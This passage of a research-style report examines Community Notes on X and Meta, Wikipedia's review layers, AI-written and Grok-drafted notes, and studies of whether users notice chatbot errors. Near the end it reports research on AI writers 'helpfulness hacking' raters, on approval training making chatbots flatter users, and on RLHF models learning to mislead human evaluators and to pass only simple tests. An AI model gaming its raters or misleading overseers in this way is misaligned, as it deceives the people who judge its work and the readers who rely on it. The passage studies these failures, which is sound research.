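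| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 47 hours or more | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

ISD's median falls in the second row. In the last row, the average reduction is two reposts, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. Views after the note were 13.6 per cent higher than expected in that row, perhaps because the note drew attention back to an old post. Slaughter and colleagues warn that speed alone may not explain the differences between rows, since posts that get late notes may differ in other ways.

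A larger study in Nature Communications had similar findings. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), it covered posts up to June 2024 and found that notes cut later spread by 61.2 per cent but total engagement by only 14.9 per cent, with less effect on political posts. X has changed its software since 2023 to show notes sooner, but ISD found no improvement on the median delay of 14.3 hours from the programme's first year worldwide.

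### How many errors get a visible note

Most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12 per cent of notes calling a post misleading reached Helpful status, while raters rejected 3 per cent and 85 per cent remained undecided. DDIA's figure for English-language notes is lower, at 7.1 per cent, probably because it covers all submissions, including the roughly one quarter that argue a post needs no note, which X never displays.

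DDIA also found that the published share of English notes fell from 9.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.9 per cent in early 2025, and that 17 per cent of the newest notes had no ratings. Volunteers were writing notes faster than other volunteers could rate them. Some of the fall may be temporary, since DDIA downloaded the data in mid-March 2025, when the latest notes were days old. Not every unpublished note is a loss, either. The most prolific English-language contributor appears to be an automated account that submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, and X published 3 per cent of them.

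These figures are shares of notes, so they don't measure coverage, which is a share of errors. Nobody has a count of the false posts on X, and Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot supply one. Requests for notes give a partial view. Since June 2024, anyone on X with a verified phone number has been able to request a note on a post, which is the closest thing X has to a chatbot's report button. By March 2025, 1.49 million people had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, 79 per cent of which had only one request. Most requests went unanswered because no one had the job of answering them, and contributors wrote notes for just 12.5 per cent of the posts. Of the posts with requests from at least five people, 17 per cent received a public note.

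Another approach is to collect false posts first and then check them for notes. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, did this before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of the posts NewsGuard had identified carried notes and 93.1 per cent did not, which implies a sample of 188 or 189 posts. The posts spread 27 falsehoods, and posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Musk himself had promoted at least four of the false claims without getting a note.

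NewsGuard chose posts that repeated prominent falsehoods rather than a random sample, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. Some of the posts may also have been too recent to have gathered enough ratings. But prominent falsehoods are the ones most people see, and earlier samples also showed low coverage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American elections for which contributors had already written accurate notes (CCDH, 2024). X was not displaying those notes on 209 of the posts, or 74 per cent, as Fortune (2024) reported.

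A false post may lack a visible note because nobody proposed one or because a proposed note lacked support, and ISD's smaller samples help to separate these causes. ISD sampled 50 popular false posts about the hurricanes and 50 about the man who tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Visible notes appeared on 10 per cent of the hurricane posts and just over 20 per cent of the posts about the gunman. Half of the uncorrected hurricane posts had a proposed note that lacked support, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the uncorrected posts about the gunman, most of which had no proposed note.

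In Los Angeles, by contrast, dozens of people tried to correct a false claim about the vote count in the June 2026 mayoral primary. During the count, an automated Associated Press feed updated some candidates' totals sixty seconds before the others. A screenshot from that minute seemed to show that the conservative challenger, Spencer Pratt, had received none of 24,000 new votes. He had received 21,870 across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. She judged 51 of the notes accurate, and many of them linked to the county's results.

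None of the 60 appeared. Almost all had plenty of ratings, so more raters of the same kind would hardly have helped. Raters still disagreed even though the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles had checked the records and called the claim false. DiResta concludes that a party whose supporters want to believe a rumour can in effect veto its correction.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and built its own community notes system on X's algorithm. The 2026 midterms were the system's first nationwide election. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the vote. He used a language model to sort them by subject and agreed with it on 90 per cent of those he checked by hand. He counted 1,669 as political. Some corrected politicians,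 whom Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many offered opinions or needless context instead of checking a fact. Since Meta releases only the notes it displays, nobody outside the company can work out what share it did not display or which of those were accurate.

### Whether the visible notes are right

The best-known accuracy figure comes from *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Allen, Desai and colleagues, 2024), which graded a sample of 205 notes and found about 97 per cent of them accurate. That is a high rate for volunteers with no required training, and it counters the worry that a popular vote would favour popular errors. However, the notes in the sample had already passed X's test of cross-viewpoint support, and they dealt with a subject on which medical authorities had published a great deal.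 The 3 per cent error rate therefore cannot be assumed to hold for breaking news, or for submitted notes that nobody has rated yet. In the Los Angeles case, 85 per cent of the submitted notes were accurate, and eight of the others argued that the false claim was true.

A note's quality depends on its wording and sources as well as its accuracy. ISD's analysts graded the 50 notes with the most "helpful" ratings against X's criteria. Most used neutral language and more than three quarters were easy to understand, but only 64 per cent cited a broad range of reliable sources. Across the whole dataset, dozens of notes marked "helpful" referred to Kremlin-affiliated websites.

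*Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) used a program to detect persuasion techniques in two million notes written by amateurs and about 690,000 professional fact-checks. On average, the notes contained no more of these techniques than the fact-checks did. Raters marked down notes that appealed to patriotism or attacked a claim the post had not made, but they tended to prefer notes that oversimplified the consequences of something. In random pairs of one note with this fault and one without, the faulty note was rated higher about 25 percentage points more often than it was rated lower. This doesn't prove that oversimplifying raised the ratings, since those notes may have covered more popular subjects. But it gives developers reason to be careful about training a model to write whatever raters call helpful.

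Volunteers also draw on work by professionals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to fact-checking organisations in 3.5 per cent of proposed notes, compared with at least 25.9 per cent for news outlets and 17.4 per cent for other posts on X. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), who counted differently in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, put the share at 5 per cent or more of English-language notes. Both figures are much lower than the majority implied by DiResta's remark that notes usually cite professional fact-checkers.

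Note writers probably rely on professional fact-checkers more than their links show, because they can learn from a fact-check that a claim is false and then cite the original document. About 21 per cent of notes that link to fact-checkers reached Helpful status, compared with 12 per cent of notes overall. The rate for notes with these links was highest, at 27 per cent, when the writer leaned right. If platforms stop paying for professional fact-checking, they may therefore weaken the notes that are meant to replace it.

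### Which side gets corrected

In the United States, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading on X (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*). This may be because Community Notes contributors are harder on Republicans, or because Republicans post more falsehoods.

Contributors take sides. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that they disproportionately flag their opponents' posts and rate notes by their own side as more helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, describes clusters of contributors who share an ideology. But Renault and colleagues conclude that biased ratings cannot explain the gap, because a note needs support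 from both sides to appear.

Their argument doesn't account for how contributors choose what to check. Raters can approve only notes that somebody has written. If more contributors enjoy checking Republicans than Democrats, more false Republican posts will get notes, even if both parties post falsehoods at the same rate.

The success rate of notes is a rough test of whether contributors look harder for faults in posts by right-leaning users. If they did, they would presumably write weaker notes on those posts, and fewer would pass. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that among American posts with a proposed note, 12.9 per cent of those by right-leaning users got one with Helpful status, compared with 8.3 per cent of those by left-leaning users. This suggests that the right posts more falsehoods, but it is not conclusive because the figures leave out deleted posts. By the time the researchers collected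 the data, users had deleted a third of the posts with a Helpful note and only 15 per cent of the others. If left-leaning users are quicker to delete posts after a correction, that could explain some or all of the difference.

A larger problem is that both sides' falsehoods often stay uncorrected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. They inferred the politics of users in 13 countries from the members of parliament each user followed, then compared the results with the formula's line of opinion. In every country the line closely matched the main political divide, so even true notes about that divide tend to fail. Notes about elections were less likely to reach Helpful status in all four countries where the researchers tested this.

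| Election | Election notes reaching Helpful status | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation, which no party defends, reached Helpful status 39 per cent of the time. Among posts with a proposed note, 3 per cent of Elon Musk's and fewer than 0.1 per cent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign received a Helpful note.

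The lower success rate would not be a problem if election notes were worse than others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not grade the notes for accuracy. In a small review, ISD analysts read the 25 notes about the 2024 American elections with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and within X's rules. X had published two. Together with the Los Angeles case, this suggests that the formula withholds many sound notes about elections, though 25 notes are too few to estimate how many.

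X could show more notes by lowering the required score or changing the penalties in the formula, so the company partly chooses how much contested material goes uncorrected. ISD suspects that people on all sides trust the notes partly because they rarely address the issues that divide people. If so, a system that corrected more political falsehoods would lose some of the trust that makes its corrections persuasive.

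### Wikipedia's layers of reviewers

About one in eleven notes on X cites Wikipedia as a source. A correction on Wikipedia usually takes effect as soon as one person saves it, whereas volunteers on X vote on a note before the public sees it. Anyone who disagrees with a Wikipedia correction can reverse it and argue the point on the article's discussion page.

Several layers of reviewers check changes to Wikipedia. Bots, programs that edit without a person approving each change, remove obvious vandalism within seconds. Volunteers called patrollers watch a running list of recent edits and deal with much of what the bots miss, often with software that highlights suspicious changes. Readers and regular editors of an article may catch the rest later. Administrators, experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, can delete pages, restrict who edits them and block accounts.

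Obvious damage to Wikipedia disappears quickly. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with History Flow Visualizations*, found that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes, even before the present bots existed. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated that in 42 per cent of cases no more than about one person saw the damaged page before its repair. These repair times are not comparable with X's 15 hours for a disputed claim, because people can see that a page has gone blank without consulting a source.

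ClueBot NG, a Wikipedia bot that learned to recognise vandalism from edits people had labelled, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compared those periods with normal ones and found that the typical time to reverse a bad edit almost doubled without the bot. People eventually reversed the damage the bot would have caught, so its main contribution was speed. Wikipedia's other layers of review made the system slow down instead of fail, whereas a note on X that gets stuck in the voting has no other route to publication.

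Flagging software also changes whose edits patrollers reverse. Patrollers tend to scrutinize newcomers and people without accounts, and to trust established editors. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) compared edits just above and just below the score at which a program flags an edit as possibly damaging. Patrollers reversed flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for established editors, whose mistakes they might otherwise have overlooked. Other editors were also less likely to undo those reversals, which suggests that the additional reversals were mostly justified. A company could use a similar program to direct reviewers to conversations in which no user has complained.

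Plausible falsehoods last much longer than vandalism. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined more than 20,000 deliberately invented Wikipedia articles. Reviewers flagged about nine in ten of these hoaxes within a day, but about one in a hundred survived for more than a year. When people were shown a genuine article and a hoax side by side, they identified the hoax 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A program that also considered who had created the article and how other articles linked to it was right 86 per cent of the time. The study includes only hoaxes that somebody caught, so the true survival rate is higher by an unknown amount.

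In an extreme case on Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor spent about ten years inventing episodes of medieval Russian history across some 200 articles, as Sixth Tone recounts in *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History* (2022). The articles were long, detailed and full of references, and other editors trusted their author. A novelist looking for material discovered the fraud in 2022 when he tried to follow up the story of a silver mine. Language models can easily produce text that is just as long, detailed and full of references, and few of their readers check those references.

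Wikipedia has had some success getting political opponents to work on the same text. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, estimated editors' politics from whether they mostly worked on liberal or conservative topics. Articles by a balanced mix of committed editors from both sides were of higher quality than articles by one side or by moderates. The mixed groups argued longer on the discussion pages and cited Wikipedia's rules on sources and neutrality more often. A Wikipedia editor who dislikes a sentence can propose another wording, while a rater on X can only vote on the note as it stands.

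The study cannot rule out that better articles attract a wider range of editors. It also measured quality with software trained on Wikipedia's own grades, which reflect completeness and sourcing more than factual accuracy. Still, the results suggest that disagreement can improve a correction if people must agree on one text under shared rules of evidence.

Those rules need people willing to enforce them. *The Case of Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a report for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, describes how a small group of administrators and their allies controlled the Croatian edition for most of a decade. They slanted its coverage of history in a nationalist direction and blocked editors who objected. Readers and journalists had complained publicly since at least 2013, but the group kept control until 2020. By contrast, in 2015 volunteers on the much larger English edition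 traced and blocked 381 accounts that had been used to write promotional articles for money. The difference suggests that a crowd needs enough independent members and a way to appeal to someone above those in charge.

### One reader instead of thousands

A chatbot's answers have a much smaller audience than a post or an encyclopedia article. The false posts about the Los Angeles election drew 60 notes from about 25 million views, or about one note per 400,000 views. If chatbot users wrote corrections at that rate, a company could give the same false answer to 100,000 people and probably hear from none of them. The rate for chatbots might be higher, because only registered contributors can write notes on X, and many would see no need to add another. Clicking a thumbs-down is also much easier than writing a note, though most of the posts that people only reported on X never got a note.

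Much of the checking on X also comes from people who disagree with the person who posted. But usually only the person who asked reads a chat answer, and they may be pleased to see it confirm a false assumption in their question. A developer who relied on complaints would hear little about such answers, even though someone with different views would have objected. The developer could get closer to the conditions on X by removing personal details from a sample of answers and showing them to people who disagree with each other.

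The 97 per cent accuracy of the vaccine notes will not carry over to corrections in chats either, because nobody else rates an ordinary user's correction unless the company arranges it.

A delay in correcting a mistake may do less harm with a model than with a post. By the time a note is two days old, almost everyone who was going to share the post has done so. A model keeps making the same mistake until somebody changes the model, so a correction that arrives two weeks late can still protect most of the people who would have got the wrong answer.

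## Field data: volunteers correcting notes written by AI

Volunteers on X now correct both each other and AI models. X began letting AI programs write Community Notes in September 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Volunteers rate the AI notes and, on some, also tell the model what to change. This makes the notes a close real-world test of whether scattered corrections can reveal a deployed model's mistakes, although the volunteers have an easier task than most chatbot users.

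### AI and people write, only people rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which AI programs and people both submit notes, but only people rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X, and the rest worked at American universities. They believe public trust in the notes depends more on who approves them than on who writes them. AI could cover far more posts, and people would still write about breaking news and specialised subjects that models miss.

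A developer would also use the ratings to train the AI writer, a method the paper calls *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. The developer first trains a reward model to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. A program then combines the predictions into an expected note intercept, X's measure of support across viewpoints. Training makes the writer more likely to produce drafts with a high expected intercept. A note that a large majority likes and everyone else dislikes would therefore get a low reward, unlike in ordinary preference tuning.

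### How a collaborative note is made

Since February 2026, Grok has drafted notes on X with volunteers' help. X calls these Collaborative Notes. De and colleagues, all at the University of Washington, describe the process. It starts when a contributor with a strong record of helpful notes flags a post. Grok reads the post, the replies, any pictures or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, look like spam or seem likely to be inaccurate. The system makes up to ten attempts.

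Contributors then rate the draft and may add a suggestion in their own words. One contributor pointed out that a video of people dancing on a train dated from 2024, not 2026. Once a draft has five ratings, X's formula can score it. The system also assesses whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It readily replaces an unhelpful note but replaces a helpful one only for a strong reason, such as an inaccuracy. Contributors learn whether it accepted their suggestions. Each new version counts as a separate note and must collect its own ratings.

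De and colleagues collected the complete record up to 5 May 2026, which contains 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about 10,600 of those 211,850 entries, or one in twenty, included a written suggestion.

### What the suggestions changed

Two fifths of the suggestions disputed a claim in the note, 21 per cent concerned the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note, and 16 per cent asked for more context. The rest criticised the sources (7 per cent), expressed personal opinions (7 per cent), objected to AI writing notes (5 per cent) or edited the wording (4 per cent). Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable.

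Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of the criticisms of sources and 31.3 per cent of the edits to wording, but only 4 per cent of the objections to AI and 1.2 per cent of the personal opinions. The paper's abstract, however, lists factual corrections and added context as the most likely to succeed. Vague suggestions failed more often than specific ones. De and colleagues used a Grok model and a prompt from X's code to decide whether a revision had adopted a suggestion, so these rates depend on how Grok classified its own revisions.

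To find out which suggestions improved the notes, the researchers analysed 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and the formula had scored both the old and new versions. They used a regression to estimate how much the score changed with each kind of suggestion, holding constant the other kinds, the number of suggestions and the starting score. A note normally needs a score of 0.40 to appear.

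Disputing a claim was associated with a score gain of 0.085, commenting on the rules or the need for a note with 0.086, and editing the wording with 0.081. Adding context, criticizing sources and including a link had no statistically clear effect. Grok was therefore most likely to adopt a kind of suggestion that did little to raise the score. Suggestions from the most active raters were associated with somewhat larger gains, and those from strongly partisan raters with smaller ones.

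On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first, which suggests that the volunteers' feedback helped. But the system is quickest to rewrite notes that raters have marked down. Some of those will have scored badly only because of who happened to rate them first, and they would tend to score higher the second time even if the text were no better. The raters also change between versions, since only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version also rated the second. Showing both versions to new raters at the same time would be a better test.

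### Why so few of them appear

Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI-written notes and 9.0 per cent of human-written ones. Even if each version of a note counts separately towards the 1.8 per cent figure, at most about 3 per cent of the posts can have received a visible collaborative note.

De and colleagues think a lack of ratings is a large part of the reason. The median collaborative note had five raters, counting everyone who rated any of its versions. The table shows how the roughly nine imaginary zero ratings calculated in *Needs More Ratings* affect the scores of notes with five raters. The "eventual score" is what a note would reach if it kept getting ratings like those it already has.

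| Kind of note | Median number of raters | Share of eventual score credited so far | Eventual score needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 5 | 36% | 1.12 |
| Other AI-written | 12 | 57% | 0.70 |
| Human-written | 23 | 72% | 0.56 |

Because the highest possible rating is 1, a typical collaborative note has almost no chance of passing, however good it is. Since late 2025, X has used a second scoring model that can pass notes with fewer ratings, but in June 2026 notes still needed about ten ratings in practice.

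De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next and asking earlier raters to come back. They also want newer contributors to take part. People who rate collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rate other notes, and they were more polarised. The feedback therefore comes mainly from a small group of experienced raters. Collaborative notes do reach posts that other writers neglect, since 76.5 per cent of the posts had no other proposed note. Some of those posts may have been harder to check or less interesting to raters, which would also lower the success rate.

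### Rater attention is the scarce input

A company can generate more notes by paying for more computing, but each note still needs about ten unpaid volunteers to read the post, consider the sources and give a verdict. According to *Briefing*, which DiResta (2026) wrote with Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman of Indicator, 88 per cent of all notes are waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years.

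Waiting seldom solves the problem, because raters move on to newer posts. *Needs More Ratings* identified older notes that needed only more ratings, and found that 44 per cent of them received none from established raters after their first day, and 69 per cent received none after their third. An unnecessary note therefore does harm even if it never appears, because it takes raters' attention away from a better note while that note's post is still spreading.

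X limits this waste by restricting which AI programs may write and how much. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules. Its six authors all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they were evaluating their own system. A new AI writer has to pass an automated test on its latest 50 trial notes, of which at least 95 per cent must have working links and at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse. Another program, trained on past ratings, checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

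After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject at least eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a verdict, the quota drops to two a day. Writers with good records also get a wider choice of posts.

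X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is built to use few ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research and draft notes, and several filters discard the weaker drafts. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, counting repeat attempts. It submitted notes for about 40,000 of these, and raters approved about 3,600.

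During those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the helpful ones while using 22 per cent of the ratings. The other writers, human and AI, therefore needed nearly four times as many ratings for each helpful note. Some of that difference comes from choosing promising posts and deleting failing notes early rather than writing better notes.

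Miller and colleagues also report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025, just before the first AI writer started, and September 2026. They describe AI writing as an addition to human work. But DiResta found that the Community Writer's accounts wrote 55 per cent of the helpful notes in September 2026, which leaves at most 45 per cent for people. If both figures are right, people wrote at least 16 per cent fewer helpful notes a day than a year earlier, because 45 per cent of a total 1.86 times as large is about 84 per cent of the earlier number. The comparison does not show why. AI writers may have reached the posts first or drawn raters away from human notes, or people may have written less.

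Another way to save attention would be to publish notes on less evidence. *Needs More Ratings*, by Alec Laprevotte of Harvard, tests a rule that approves a note if, on eight measures, its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. The measures include support and opposition from each side. When Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 past notes, it approved 75 per cent of the notes X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. Raters judged these additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's formula had approved. This test on past notes could not show how knowing the rule would change people's behaviour.

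### Are the AI notes better?

Two studies that compared AI notes with human ones seem to contradict each other. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes from seven months. Spence Purnell, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote it, according to the institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform*. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built an AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

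| Study | Notes compared | AI notes reaching Helpful status | Human notes reaching Helpful status |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. At the time of Li and Bakker's test, AI writers could work only on posts that enough users had flagged, whereas people could write about any post. Human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's program worked on succeeded at the same rate as AI notes in the R Street data. R Street's human total also includes a kind of note that AI writers cannot submit, in which the writer argues that a post is not misleading. If none of those reached Helpful status, the success rate for the remaining human notes would be 10.8 per cent.

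Li and Bakker's raw figures, however, understate how well their AI writer did. It had to wait for users to flag a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes appeared first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and having fewer ratings held down their scores. The researchers therefore also compared the 108,169 individual ratings.

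On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. To compare the notes on equal terms, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18, but the difference in how many reached Helpful status was not statistically significant.

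R Street Institute's data also show that AI writers waste raters' time by writing notes on posts that don't need them. Overall, AI writers needed 304 ratings for each helpful note, compared with 908 for human writers. But half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes said the post needed no note, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke. Volunteers spent about 6,900 hours giving AI notes such ratings, assuming each rating took a minute and a half.

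The study proposes relieving the volunteers with AI raters, clearly labelled and given less weight than human raters. That would increase the number of ratings but weaken the human check that Li and colleagues based the whole design on. The AI raters might also share the AI writers' blind spots, as the nine models in Kohli's experiment shared their errors. Li and colleagues suggest more modest help, in which one model criticises a note, another defends it, and a person decides.

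A fairly small group of researchers produced these studies. Li, Bakker, De and De's co-author Martin Saveski all co-wrote the 2025 proposal with X's staff. The think tank R Street had no part in that proposal but uses its results to argue against European-style regulation of online content.

### Approved is not the same as accurate

All four evaluations measure success by rater approval. None had independent fact-checkers review a sample of AI notes, so every measure would improve if a writer learned to produce polished but inaccurate notes that raters liked.

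Li and colleagues foresaw this, warning of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI writer trained for high ratings becomes good at writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They expected the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also feared that notes would converge on a bland, inoffensive style.

X trained one of the Community Writer's two writing models on what people had previously found helpful, and trained a filter to predict which notes would reach Helpful status. Similar training on user approval has made chatbots flatter people. A note can't pass by flattering only one side, but it could still pass with a mistake that both sides find plausible.

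Some other safeguards check evidence more directly. If a note says that a picture is old or out of context, one filter compares screenshots of the post and the cited source, and requires an exact match. Grok's false claim about the Gaza photograph should fail such a test, because there is no matching picture from Iraq.

Human raters catch some errors too. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note about a September 2025 event that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another that called him a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. Almost any reader could spot those mistakes, however, so catching them reveals little about how raters handle less obvious errors, such as a wrong date or a misread study. Withholding a note also doesn't always stop its error from spreading. Grok repeated the mistaken note about MSNBC's protest footage, also written by an AI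 program, while it was still unapproved.

X already has much of what it would need to test directly for helpfulness hacking. On a random tenth of posts, the Community Writer may submit a note from the specially trained Grok alongside one from the ordinary model, if both pass the filters. Fact-checkers could grade each pair for accuracy without knowing which model wrote which note. If the trained model's notes got better ratings but contained more errors, that would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. Miller and colleagues leave the comparison of writing methods to future work.

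### X writes the notes and sets the rules

When Indicator counted the eight dominant AI accounts in May 2026, it thought hobbyists and researchers ran them. According to R Street Institute's study, nobody outside X knew who ran the AI accounts, apart from one developer who had described his own. It became clear that X operated most of them only when Miller and colleagues published their paper and code that autumn. In September, according to DiResta, six accounts run by X wrote more than 90 per cent of all notes from AI writers, as well as the 55 per cent of helpful notes.

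Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misleading posts away from X. The company now writes most of the visible notes and controls the scoring formula, the quotas and the selection of posts that AI writers receive. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer has no private access and obeys the same quotas as any other AI writer. DiResta points out that X still has advantages of scale and cost. It can run Grok and search posts for free, while outsiders have to pay.

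DiResta encountered these obstacles when she built an AI writer to check claims about the 2026 midterm elections. Many state and local government websites block automated programs, and officials often answer rumours on social networks that her program could not read without paid access. The program often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already said in public.

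The case for the arrangement is that people make the final decision and outsiders can check the results. Anyone can download the notes and ratings, rerun the scoring formula and read the Community Writer's code, which includes a list of its accounts. Critics used that public data to measure X's dominance. X cannot make a note appear just by writing it. Raters turn down most of the notes its accounts submit, and about 9 per cent reach Helpful status, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes displayed shows how much people value them.

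This is a much stronger check than users have over an ordinary chatbot, whose maker keeps the ratings private. But the open data did not reveal everything that mattered, since people were confused for months about who ran the accounts. Raters can also judge only the notes that get written. A writer that picks posts by predicting approval will tend to avoid subjects on which the two sides rarely agree. The quotas push outside writers the same way, because a hit rate of 7 per cent allows only 29 notes a day. Elections are one such subject, and X's AI writers were already working at full scale when NewsGuard found so few notes on false midterm posts, as The Straits Times reported.

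## User studies, surveys and chat logs: which errors users notice and report

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a contract clause wants to use it, and looks for mistakes only if something seems off, unlike Community Notes contributors, who open a post in order to check it. For the user's correction to help anyone, they have to notice the error, tell the model or the company about it, and be right, and some errors are lost at each of these steps.

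Most experiments measure only whether users relied on the AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compared 18 studies of people using AI output. All 18 examined whether users relied on the answer, six examined whether they checked it, and only two examined whether they doubted it. So when a study finds that people followed a wrong answer, it seldom shows whether they missed the error or had doubts and followed it anyway. The difference matters to developers because users who had doubts had something to report.

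### Noticing an error

In 2024, researchers tested how well people could judge the work of two language models that were small even then. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Ten engineering and computer science students judged short programs. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning with a reward model.)

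The evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question, given a passage of roughly 4,000 words and the model's argument for its answer. They had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more when they judged correctly. Some outputs came from a model before RLHF and some from the same model afterwards, and the evaluators did not know which.

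The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One had learned from evaluators who judged arguments without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. The figures for how often people approved wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

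| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before | All judgments that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, untimed judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

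After RLHF, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but people approved of them more. On the passages, evaluators chose between two answers, so random guessing would have caught half the wrong ones. With the RLHF models, they caught 30 to 35 per cent. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if 11 independent evaluators each have a 35 per cent chance of catching a wrong answer, a majority will catch it about 15 per cent of the time. A developer looking for faults does not need a majority, though, because a reviewer has plenty to investigate if a third of readers object to an answer and explain why.

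The evaluators did not reduce their effort after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes on passages both before and after it and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. Models trained on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards misled people far less often. The time limit was tight, and people asking about their own documents would know them better, but unlike ordinary users, these evaluators were paid to look for errors.

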